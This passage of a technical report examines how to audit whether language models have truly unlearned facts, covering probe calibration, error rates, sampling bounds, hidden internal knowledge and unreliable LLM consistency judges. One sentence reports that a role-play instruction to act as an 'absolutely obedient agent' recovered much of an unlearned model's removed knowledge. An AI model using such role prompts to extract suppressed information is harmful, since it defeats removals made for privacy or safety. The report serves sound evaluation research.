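Random pruning is good enough for a developer who needs one workable removal set. Any seed returns a set without superfluous deletions, and a pass over 400 facts takes at most 400 runs of forward chaining. The developer can also try a few dozen seeds and choose the set that preserves the most conclusions. If the auditor has a list of supports, a greedy method is just as easy to use and has a bound on the size of its result.

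Random pruning is also enough to roughly rank unlearning methods, provided that the auditor checks success by forward chaining and uses the same removal sets for all methods. The auditor cannot use it to claim that a method's recall is below some value, because one more seed could raise that recall.

A claim that no smaller removal set exists needs separate evidence, which is sometimes easy to get. As described earlier, the number of disjoint supports is a lower bound on the size of any removal set. In the example with ten groups, {t} and the ten copies of {h, f1} are 11 disjoint supports. If a seed returns a removal set with 11 facts, that set is a smallest one and the auditor can stop. The size of the smallest set found so far is an upper bound. If it is larger than the lower bound, the implicit hitting-set loop can start from the supports already found and close the gap, whereas more seeds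 can only lower the upper bound.

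## Errors in probing single facts

Every method so far starts from a list of the facts the model holds, so errors in that list can make the result wrong even if the computation is exact. Suppose a developer has deleted only t from the running example. The target still follows from h and f1. But if the auditor's probe wrongly indicates that the model has also lost h, forward chaining on the resulting list will not derive the target.

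### From answers to a list of facts

Wei and colleagues turn each candidate fact into a question about whether a relation links two names, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as possible answers. They also tried letting the model choose from a list of relations, but it often picked ones that did not hold. To find a good wording, they tested several templates on 370 true triples and 370 false but plausible ones.

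The model assigns a probability to each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, answers with a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was badly calibrated because its probabilities were far too low for how often it was right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.475. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T, for a fixed temperature T, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 increases the probability of the most likely answer, but the order of the answers never changes. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.031, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.083 to 0.067.

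Wei and colleagues then compute the entropy of the three probabilities,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely and the third is impossible. They accept a fact if "Yes" is the likeliest answer and the entropy is at most 1. The following examples, calculated here, show how this works:

| Yes | No | Unknown | Entropy | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
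| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | No |
| 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.18 | No |

Applying temperature scaling with T = 1/3 to the first row gives the second, so calibration alone can determine whether a fact gets onto the list. In the last two rows, the entropy rule oddly accepts a fact with a 55 per cent probability of "Yes" but rejects one with 70 per cent. Stricter thresholds largely avoid this. At an entropy of exactly 0.5, the probability of "Yes" is always between 0.890 and 0.916.

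Unlearning can also damage a model's ability to answer in the required format. If the model no longer produces "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", the probe rejects the fact, and the damage looks like forgetting. This happened when Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Gemma.

### Measured forgetting when supporting facts count

Wei and colleagues used this probe to test how much unlearning methods achieve once supporting facts are taken into account. They chose 200 target facts that each of the two models held from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million triples built largely from Wikipedia. They applied five unlearning methods, training either all the parameters or a small added set, on either plain sentences or the probe's own questions, which gave 20 settings per model.

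For each target, they searched for paths of up to three accepted facts from its subject to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated how strongly these facts implied the target, on a scale from 0 to 5. The forgetting score is the relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so 1 means nothing supports the target any more and 0 means no change. For comparison, they computed the score from the target fact alone.

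Counting the supporting facts lowered the score in all 40 settings, and in more than half of them by over 30 per cent. Four of the settings show the range:

| Model | Method | Trained on | Target alone | With supporting facts | Nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | NPO, added parameters | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama | NPO, added parameters | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
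| Llama | NegGrad+, all parameters | Questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 |
| Qwen | NegGrad+, all parameters | Sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on other facts. Its score of 0.904 on Llama is hardly a success, because the model also changed its answers to most questions about nearby facts. In the two rows for NPO (negative preference optimisation), training on the probe's own questions raised the score from 0.010 to 0.585, but the model may partly have learned not to answer "Yes" to questions in that format. An auditor should therefore use questions that the developer did not train on.

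One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised its entropy from 0.252 to 1.127, so the probe rejected it. The model still contained the fact that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts, which is plausible but not certain.

Wei and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. Some disagreements were human errors. In one case, the human rating was 0 because the annotators had overlooked the target itself among 47 listed facts. In another, the human rating was 4 and the judge's was 1. The human rating relied on a path that placed Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, inside Pineville, one of the county's own towns. The model had accepted this falsehood with an entropy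 of only 0.358.

The entropy threshold also affects the result. When Wei and colleagues lowered it, so that only more confident answers counted, measured forgetting increased because weakly held facts dropped out of the supports. A strict threshold can therefore make unlearning look more successful than it was, but loosening it lets in more facts that the model does not hold.

### Misses and false alarms

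A probe misses when it reports a kept fact as gone, and raises a false alarm when it reports a missing fact as kept. Misses hide leaks, and false alarms indicate leaks that don't exist.

Suppose the developer has removed t and kept the other six facts, and the probe misses each kept fact independently with probability 0.1. The auditor detects the leak if the probe finds h and at least one of the three routes from Xavier to Wyatt. The direct route fails with probability 0.1. Each route through a sibling needs two facts, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The chance of detecting the leak is therefore

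0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.19) ≈ 0.897.

More siblings would barely help, because every derivation needs h and the chance of detection cannot exceed 0.9, the chance of finding h. An auditor with a second, independent probe should use it on h. Accepting h when either probe finds it raises the chance of detection to 0.986, whereas a second probe of f1 raises it only to 0.8997. Facts that appear in many supports matter most for detection, and a greedy method also deletes them first.

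Long supports are harder to detect. If the only support has ten facts, the probe finds all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

False alarms become a problem when the auditor asks about many facts that the model does not hold. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, asking about 500 removed facts produces about ten phantom facts, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 24,000. If the model has kept another 50 facts and the probe finds 45 of them, almost a fifth of the resulting list is phantom. A wide search makes this worse. Wei and colleagues ask about all 37 relations for every candidate pair of names, and most of these combinations are false. A person with 100 candidate neighbours requires 3,700 questions, which would produce up to 74 phantoms at the same error rate.

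A phantom fact can combine with facts the model does hold to complete a derivation. After a successful deletion of t and h, the auditor wrongly reports a leak if the probe accepts t, or if it accepts h and finds a route from Xavier to Wyatt. At the error rates above, this happens about 4 per cent of the time. In an audit of 200 such targets, the auditor would wrongly report leaks for about eight successful deletions.

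### What a verified support proves

An auditor can avoid most false leaks by rechecking the facts in each apparent support. We call a support verified if the auditor has established that the model holds every fact in it, for example by asking several differently worded questions. Repeating the same question doesn't help if the probe reads answer probabilities, because they will be the same each time. Even differently worded questions can share an error, so verification is never perfect, but the auditor only has to check two or three facts at a time instead of several hundred.

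If verification is correct, two guarantees follow, both derived here:

- One verified support proves a leak. The model holds all its facts and the rules derive the target from them. By monotonicity, no fact that the probe missed could undo this.
- The size of a smallest hitting set of the verified supports is a lower bound on the number of further deletions needed, for the same reason as in the implicit hitting-set loop.

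Misses can make the lower bound too low but never too high. Suppose the developer has deleted t and is not allowed to delete h. The remaining supports are {f1}, {s, f2} and {b, f3}, so three further deletions are needed. If the probe has missed b, the auditor can verify only {f1} and {s, f2}, and the lower bound is two. Two is still a valid lower bound, but deleting one fact from each of these two supports would leave the route through Ben intact.

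Finding no support proves nothing unless the auditor has an upper limit on the probe's miss rate, since a probe that always answered "No" would never find a support. If the probe misses any given kept fact with probability at most m, it misses at least one fact of a k-fact support with probability at most km, even if the errors are related. To guarantee a 95 per cent chance of detecting a leak through a three-fact support, m must be no more than about 1.7 per cent. If m is 10 per cent, the guaranteed chance is only 70 per cent.

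Even when the chance of detecting a leak is high, a leak can remain likely after a clean result if leaks are common. In the running example, the chance of detection is 0.897. If there are no false alarms and leaks occur after half of all deletions of this kind, a clean result leaves a 9 per cent chance of a leak, which rises to 48 per cent if leaks occur after 90 per cent of such deletions.

Measuring the miss rate is difficult because the auditor needs facts that the model is known to hold. A model may answer "No" to one of the 370 true triples of Wei and colleagues because it never learned that fact. EDU-RELAT is better suited because Wu and colleagues trained the models on every fact in it. The measured rate may still be too low for facts near the target, since unlearning can make a model avoid questions about them.

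False alarms are easier to measure because false triples are easy to invent. But even if a probe rejected all 370 false triples in a test, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, it would wrongly report about four of 500 removed facts as still present.

### Sampling many answers

Many audits record only one answer to each question, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. In normal use, models usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that never appears under greedy decoding may appear after a few attempts.

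Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore sample many answers to the same question and bound the probability of a leak. They use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the highest leak probability that is still compatible with the number of leaks observed, at a chosen level of confidence. If none of n answers leaks the fact, the 95 per cent bound is

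1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. A hundred clean answers give a bound of 3.0 per cent, and three leaks in a hundred give 7.6 per cent.

They tested a Llama-2 model whose developers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the removal had worked, but for 38 per cent of the questions the bound was above 10 per cent. A bound that high is not by itself evidence of a leak, because it stays above 10 per cent until there are 29 clean answers. But here sampling also produced correct answers.

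Scholten and colleagues use a looser bound for answers that leak only part of the information. With 1,024 samples, this bound cannot fall below 3.8 per cent, whereas the bound for a simple count of leaks can fall to 0.3 per cent. An auditor who asks about single facts should therefore score each answer as right or wrong.

Each bound covers only one question. An auditor who computes 400 bounds at 95 per cent confidence can expect up to 20 to fail. To be 95 per cent confident in all 400 at once, the auditor can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/400. The bound for a fact with no observed leaks then becomes about 9/n, so reaching the same bound takes three times as many answers.

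Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what a persistent user could obtain. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers reveals the fact. If c of n sampled answers do so, an unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With two leaks in 200 answers, the leak rate is 1 per cent, but the estimated chance of at least one leak in 64 attempts is 54 per cent. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply with the number of attempts for almost all the unlearning methods they tested on three benchmarks.

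A correct answer among many attempts can also be luck. One of their questions asks which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. Three unlearned models failed under greedy decoding but gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. A model retrained without the documents to be forgotten did the same. It may have guessed the number or learned it in earlier training. The auditor should therefore compare the unlearned model's leak rate with that of a model that never learned the fact.

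It also matters whether an outsider could recognise the right answer. If a model names Xavier as Camila's husband in one answer out of 64 and other men in the rest, someone who does not already know learns very little. The leak is more serious when the outsider can check each answer, as with a password.

### Knowledge that questions miss

Confidence bounds from sampling apply only to the exact prompt wording used. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, found that telling one unlearned model to play an absolutely obedient agent raised its score on the removed facts from 0.456 to 0.805. The same instruction lowered the scores of some other models.

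An auditor can also ask about too few facts. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, expanded MUSE, a benchmark that uses only 100 questions to test the removal of news articles, by extracting facts from the articles and generating 69,609 questions. By a strict measure that requires the full wording of the reference answer, a version of gradient ascent reduced the number of remembered answers from 33 to 18 on the original questions, a fall of 45 per cent. On the larger set, it reduced them from 4,688 to 3,702, a fall of 21 per cent, so the original questions made unlearning look about twice as effective.

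The larger set also has errors, since only 76 per cent of the extracted facts were accurate. Jiang and colleagues excluded almost a third of the facts because they appear in documents the model was allowed to keep. This makes sense when the request concerns certain documents, but when it concerns a fact, an auditor should include these facts, because a support leaks the target whichever document it came from.

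Models hold some information that does not appear in their answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) scores candidate answers using either a model's internal computations or its outputs, and compares how well each method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Across three models, the internal scores showed on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the output scores. DUMIC exploits the same kind of gap by decoding inner layers.

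In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) looked for traces that survive unlearning. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal representation of a text, whether the text belonged to the set to be forgotten. They measured residual knowledge as the information about membership in this set that the original and unlearned models share, which is at most one bit per text. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU, a method that directly alters the internal representations of the unwanted text. A model retrained without the texts had 0.002 bits.

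These figures are lower bounds, because a better classifier might extract more. A high value is strong evidence that a trace remains, but a low value does not rule one out. Verified supports have the same asymmetry. The classifiers also detect something other than the facts themselves, since knowing that a text about Camila was in the set to be forgotten does not reveal who her husband is. Still, models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attacks that restore forgotten information, so a high value is a good reason to question the model further.

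Whether hidden knowledge counts as a leak depends on what access people have to the model. Someone who can only chat with it cannot read its inner layers, but anyone can once a developer publishes the parameters.

### Missing rules and probable inferences

Even with a perfect list of facts, an audit can wrongly find no leak if an adversary knows a rule that the auditor lacks, because the adversary may use that rule to derive the target from facts that seemed harmless. Both guarantees for verified supports still hold. An additional rule can create new derivations but cannot remove old ones, so any proven leak remains and the lower bound is still valid.

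Many useful rules are only probable. Wei and colleagues give the example that someone who plays for a city's club probably lives in that city. If an auditor treats this rule as certain, a verified support proves only that an adversary could make a reasonable guess. *GONE* tests the two kinds of inference separately. It uses facts from Wikidata for strict chains of reasoning and facts from ConceptNet for looser associations, such as what an object is used for.

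Weak clues can also add up. Suppose an outsider starts by giving the target a probability of 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each of two independent clues multiplies the odds by four. One clue raises the probability to 31 per cent and both raise it to 64 per cent. If the auditor counts anything above 50 per cent as a leak, the two clues form a support only when combined. The theory of hitting sets still applies as long as no additional fact can lower the probability. Contrary evidence breaks this condition, as the fact about Wyatt's birth mother did earlier.

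Wei and colleagues let the judge weigh such evidence instead of writing down probabilities. They acknowledge that the judge may miss subtle inferences and that a real adversary may reason better.

### Choosing the next question

When every question takes time or money, an auditor should start with the most informative ones. De Kleer and Williams choose circuit measurements in this way, picking the one after which the expected entropy of the possible diagnoses is lowest. If H is the current entropy, the expected entropy after measuring a quantity x with m possible values is

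H + Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) + p(U) log m,

where the sum runs over the possible values v, and p(U) is the total probability of the diagnoses that predict no value for x. The best measurement is usually one that divides the probability evenly between its possible results.

In de Kleer and Williams's worked example, the readings of 10 and 12 leave two likely diagnoses, a faulty A1 and a faulty M1, with a probability of 0.478 each. The formula selects the output of M1 as the next measurement because the two diagnoses predict different values for it. The measured value is 6, which is the correct output for M1, and the probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest that an engineer can stop at about 0.9, or higher when a mistake would have serious consequences. Stopping at 0.9 in this example would have given the wrong diagnosis, because the faulty components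 are M2 and A2.

The method looks only one measurement ahead. Planning a whole sequence of measurements in the best way is NP-hard, as Rodler notes.

An auditor has to adapt the method, because the aim is to find out whether the target is derivable, not to learn the complete list of facts. The following calculation was made for this report. Suppose t is gone, and each of the other six facts is kept with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. If the aim were to learn the complete list, every question would be equally useful. But the target is derivable with probability

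1/2 × (1 − 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4) ≈ 0.359,

which corresponds to an entropy of 0.94 bits. With a perfect probe, the expected entropy after one question is as follows:

| Fact probed | If kept, chance of a leak | If gone, chance of a leak | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.719 | 0 | 0.43 |
| f1 | 0.500 | 0.219 | 0.88 |
| s, f2, b or f3 | 0.406 | 0.313 | 0.94 |

The auditor should ask about h first. If the model has lost it, no derivation is possible and the audit is finished. If the model holds h, the best next question is f1, which has an expected entropy of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for any sibling fact. If the model holds f1 too, the auditor has found a support. Two questions are therefore enough to finish the audit three quarters of the time.

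De Kleer and Williams assume that a measured value is correct and stays the same. If the probe makes errors, the auditor has to use its error rates to update the probabilities after each answer. With a 10 per cent miss rate and a 2 per cent false alarm rate, the expected entropy after asking about h is 0.59 instead of 0.43. The question about h is still the best one to ask first, but a "No" now leaves a 7 per cent chance of a leak.

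Exact calculations become impractical for long lists. *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction* (2014) notes that the entropy can be difficult to compute when there are many diagnoses, and 400 facts have far more possible combinations than any computer could check. An auditor can instead draw a few thousand random lists according to the current probabilities and run forward chaining on each. The auditor then calculates the share of lists that yield the target, separately for lists with and without a given fact, to estimate how much a question about that fact would help.

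## Searching with an unreliable consistency judge

When nobody can write down the rules, an auditor can give a language model a set of statements and ask whether the set as a whole is consistent. This consistency judge can be wrong even when every statement is accurate, and a search for supports relies on dozens of its verdicts in a row.

### How QXR works

QXR, the program by He and colleagues mentioned earlier, searches with a judge of this kind. The user divides the facts into groups, which may overlap, or treats the whole list as one group. QXR then repeats three steps:

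1. Ask the judge about each group, and stop if it finds every group consistent.
2. In each inconsistent group, use QuickXplain to find one minimal conflict.
3. Delete a greedy hitting set of these conflicts.

The number of queries grows at most in proportion to I · m · (1 + k log N), where I is the number of rounds, m the number of groups, k the maximum number of facts in a conflict and N the total number of facts. If all 400 facts form one group and each conflict has three facts, the bound given earlier for QuickXplain allows about 49 queries per round, or about 490 over ten rounds. Asking about every pair of facts would take 79,800 queries and could still miss a leak such as h, s and f2, which together yield the target although no two of them do.

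Anyone implementing QXR should use the current version of the paper, because the QuickXplain pseudocode in the January 2026 version never tests the background facts on their own. As printed, that pseudocode would return every fact it was given.

### Results on contradictory claims

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 statements that contained planted contradictions. They took the statements from VitaminC and FEVER, two collections of claims for training fact-checking systems. In each VitaminC set, 24 to 28 statements were compatible, and each of the other two to six contradicted one of them. They compared QXR with one-shot judging, in which the model receives the whole set once and returns the largest consistent subset.

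Precision is the share of the kept statements that belong to the correct consistent set, and recall is the share of that set that was kept. The results on VitaminC were as follows:

| Model | Precision, one-shot | Precision, QXR | Recall, one-shot | Recall, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.854 | 0.975 |
| Claude 4 | 0.956 | 0.938 | 0.877 | 0.983 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.730 | 0.990 |
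| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.995 |
| Mistral Large | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.603 | 0.978 |

One-shot judging deleted many harmless statements, while QXR deleted few. On FEVER, recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 with one-shot judging and from 0.98 to 0.99 with QXR. But QXR had slightly lower precision for four of the five models on each collection. In a removal audit, low recall would mean needless deletions, and low precision would mean that leaks remain. A developer who mainly fears leaks would therefore gain less from QXR than they might expect from the recall figures.

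QXR's advantage also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6 on FEVER, one-shot judging had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.989, compared with 0.964 for QXR. When a model can handle 30 statements at once, splitting the task into many queries mostly adds opportunities for error. The current version of the paper also includes RAMDocs, a collection of retrieved documents with conflicting evidence.

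Most of the planted conflicts in VitaminC and FEVER involve only two statements, whereas supports often have three facts. A synthetic test by He and colleagues included conflicts among three statements, such as "A happened before B", "B happened before C" and "C happened before A". One-shot judging kept almost everything, with a recall of 0.993 and a precision of 0.515. QXR's precision was higher but still poor, at 0.664. Part of its loss may come from the scoring, because deleting any one of the three statements resolves the conflict, but only one deletion counts as correct.

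### What an audit would ask the judge

None of these experiments involved an unlearned model. They tested whether a judge can find claims that contradict each other, but the facts that remain after unlearning usually leak the target by implying it, without contradicting each other.

An auditor could keep QXR's question and add "Wyatt is not Camila's child" to every set as a protected statement. A careful judge would then find h and f1 consistent with it, since Wyatt could be Xavier's child from an earlier marriage. A more useful question is whether someone who knows only these facts would conclude, with a specified level of confidence, that Wyatt is Camila's child.

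The judge must also have no prior knowledge of the target. If the target is a famous fact about Harry Potter, the judge may return "Yes" for any set, including the empty one. The auditor can check the empty set first and replace the names with invented ones. But invented names also prevent the judge from using background knowledge that a real adversary would have, such as who owns a certain building.

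### How one wrong answer misleads the search

QuickXplain chooses each test in the light of earlier answers and does not return to them. A single error can therefore spoil the result even if all later answers are correct. These two examples, worked out here, use facts from the running example after t has gone:

| Facts, in order | Wrong answer | Set returned |
|---|---|---|
| h, f1, s, f2, b, f3 | "No" for {h, f1, s} | {h, f1, f2} |
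| h, f2, b, f3 | "Yes" for {h, f2} | {h, f2} |

In the first example, the judge wrongly answers "No" when given h and f1, which together yield the target. QuickXplain therefore searches f2, b and f3 for a missing fact. It adds f2, gets a correct "Yes", and treats f2 as the missing fact. The set it returns yields the target, but f2 is unnecessary. If the hitting set then includes f2 instead of h or f1, the support {h, f1} stays intact.

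In the second example, the false "Yes" makes QuickXplain discard b and f3, even though both belong to the only support, {h, b, f3}. It returns h and f2, which show only that Ana is Camila's child.

Rechecking the returned set catches both errors. As with forward chaining, this takes k + 1 questions for a set of k facts. In the first example, the judge should now answer "Yes" for {h, f1}, so we can drop f2. In the second, it should answer "No" for {h, f2}.

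If each answer is wrong independently with probability 0.1, one round of rechecking exposes a bad set at least 90 per cent of the time. It also rejects a genuine three-fact support 34 per cent of the time, because one wrong answer out of four is enough to reject it. Taking the majority of five answers to each question reduces the false rejection rate to 3.4 per cent and takes 20 calls.

QXR stops as soon as the judge finds the remaining facts harmless, so if the judge has missed a leak, there is no returned set to recheck. If a list needs ten rounds of deletions and the judge misses a leak 10 per cent of the time, QXR completes all ten rounds only 35 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore repeat the questions about the whole list most often.

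### Voting when errors are independent

QuickXplain can need about 60 queries to find a four-fact support among 400 facts. If each answer is wrong independently with probability 0.1, all 60 are correct with probability 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002.

The auditor can ask every question r times and take the majority answer. The January 2026 version of the paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with independent errors at a rate e below 0.5, the majority is wrong with probability at most

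exp(−2r(0.5 − e)²).

For e = 0.1 and r = 23, this is about 0.00064. The chance that any of the 60 majorities is wrong is then at most 3.8 per cent, so 23 votes are enough to keep it under 5 per cent. This takes 1,380 calls. With 21 votes, the bound would be 7.2 per cent.

Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number of votes needed. An exact calculation shows that 11 votes per question are enough, for a total of 660 calls. The auditor can reduce the number of calls further by stopping as soon as one answer is four votes ahead. This takes five calls per question on average, or about 300 in all, and the total chance of failure is below 1 per cent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated a similar rule on stored answers to exam questions. The rule used 60 per cent fewer samples than always taking 50, and the majority answer was wrong equally often.

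Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, studied how many queries are needed in general when such errors occur. In their noisy decision trees, the answer to each query is wrong with some constant probability. Any search with q queries can handle this by repeating each query a number of times proportional to log q and taking the majority answer, which makes all the majority answers correct with high probability. The total number of queries then grows like q log q.

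Only some problems need the extra factor. Gu, Li and Xu (2026) prove in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* that the factor is unavoidable when, for a typical input, changing any one of many bits would change the result. The standard example is parity, which tests whether the number of ones is odd. AND, which tests whether all the bits are one, needs only a constant factor more queries than without noise, because an algorithm can reserve repeated queries for the few bits whose answers still look doubtful.

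Rechecking a support is an AND problem, since the set passes only if all k + 1 answers are as required. The number of calls needed for a reliable recheck therefore grows only in proportion to k. The lower bounds apply less directly to the search for a support, because they concern separate bits, while a judge's answers about overlapping sets depend on each other.

The exact number of questions needed also depends on how often the judge errs and on the chance of failure the auditor will accept. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, tightened the bounds on how this number depends on both. All these results assume that the judge errs independently each time a question is repeated. Feige, Peleg and colleagues (1990), in *Computing with unreliable information*, an earlier version of the 1994 paper, state this assumption: "The node faults are independent."

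### Voting when errors recur

Suppose a judge is always wrong about 1 per cent of sets and always right about the rest. A search that queries 60 different sets then has about a 55 per cent chance of getting every answer right, however many votes the auditor takes. To keep the chance of any wrong answer under 5 per cent, the judge must be always wrong about no more than about one set in 1,170.

Ding found that repeated answers from one model often share an error. When at least 80 per cent of gpt-4.1's 50 answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. In a smaller check with ten answers per question, the corresponding error rates were 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, but this can hardly explain such high error rates.

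He and colleagues also tried voting with one-shot judging, sampling several answers and keeping the statements retained in most of them. Recall fell for all five models, for example from 0.876 to 0.475 for GPT-OSS-120B. Their main experiments with QXR use one call per query. They suggest that an ensemble of different models might reduce errors that repeated calls to the same model cannot.

Different models make many of the same errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and found that when two models both missed a four-option question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so replacing weak judges with strong ones does not make their errors independent.

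The closest evidence to a removal audit comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if errors had been independent. Different prompts and temperatures made almost no difference, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the value of the panel to 1.94 votes.

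Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are disputable. But even where at least 80 per cent of the human annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The shared errors were also biased towards "contradiction", which made up 51 per cent of the wrong verdicts on pairs that all nine judges got wrong but was the right label for only 16.5 per cent of all pairs. A judge with this bias would lead QXR to delete facts because of conflicts that do not exist.

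A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

Combining answers from several models cannot help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, but that all 52 models were wrong on none of 130 science questions. The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them are wrong together, so an auditor has to measure this directly on sets with known answers. Synthetic families such as those in EDU-RELAT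 are suitable because forward chaining supplies the correct verdicts.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break down the errors of two judges in a useful way. If the judges accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

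If two judges each err 10 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average measured for written answers, both err in 3.25 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different families helped little. In one comparison, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another, shared acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

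They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor could adapt it by asking each judge separately about two statements, "the target follows from these facts" and "the target could still be false". Exactly one is true, so if both judges accept both statements, they share an error. The frequency of such cases is a lower bound on how often the judges share errors, because the method misses cases in which both accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the experiments, it detected 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers.

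### When adding facts changes the verdict

A judge can also answer "Yes" for a small set and "No" for a larger set that contains it. It may overlook two relevant facts in a long list, or it may withdraw a conclusion because of an added fact, as in the earlier example of Wyatt's birth mother. Either way, its answers are not monotone, so the proofs for QuickXplain and QXR no longer apply.

Suppose a judge detects that h and f1 yield the target when it is given at most three facts, but misses this in longer lists. It answers "No" for the full list of six, so QXR reports no leak without starting a search. Repeating the question would not help if the judge misses the pair every time.

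He and colleagues note that judgments of a whole set become less reliable as the set grows. An auditor can therefore use smaller groups, as long as every possible support fits inside one of them. To cover supports of up to three facts among 400, the auditor can divide the list into 40 blocks of ten and ask about every combination of three blocks. This takes 9,880 queries about 30 facts each, roughly the size that He and colleagues tested. Any choice of 30-fact groups that covers all the triples needs at least 2,608 queries. Grouping facts by person takes far fewer queries, but it can miss supports that involve several people, such as those based on elimination.

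Non-monotone answers also weaken the recheck. If the target becomes underivable when any single fact is left out, a monotone judge would give the same answer for all smaller sets. A non-monotone judge could still answer that the target is derivable after two facts are removed. The auditor would therefore have to ask about all 2ᵏ subsets of a support with k facts, which is only eight for a three-fact support.

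### Which guarantees still hold

The following table, derived here, applies to a search that uses a judge in place of written rules.

| Guarantee | Independent errors | Systematic errors | Non-monotone answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness: the kept facts do not yield the target | Yes, with high probability, if the auditor uses votes | No | Only for the kept facts taken all together |
| Minimality: no smaller part of a returned support yields the target | Yes, with high probability, if the auditor uses votes | No | Only if the auditor tests every subset |
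| Approximation ratio: at most 1 + ln m times as many deletions as necessary, for m listed supports | Yes, with high probability, if the auditor uses votes and keeps all supports on the list | No | No |
| Query count: the bound for QuickXplain | Yes, multiplied by the number of votes | Yes, for the size of the set returned | Yes, for the size of the set returned |

The columns for non-monotone answers assume that the judge's verdict on each set is correct. Even then, a final "No" gives limited protection, because an adversary can ignore some of the kept facts. An auditor can restore monotonicity by defining a list as leaking if any part of it yields the target. Reiter's theorem then applies again, but asking the judge once about the whole list is no longer enough to test for a leak.

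The greedy method always stays within its ratio of the smallest hitting set for the listed conflicts, whether or not they are real. This guarantees a lower bound on the size of the smallest removal set only if every listed set yields the target. The listed sets don't have to be minimal, because any removal set must hit the support inside a larger set and so hits the larger set too. The bound therefore needs only one reliable verdict per listed set, but a phantom conflict can make it too high. As shown earlier, QXR as published does not have the greedy method's ratio overall, even with a perfect judge.

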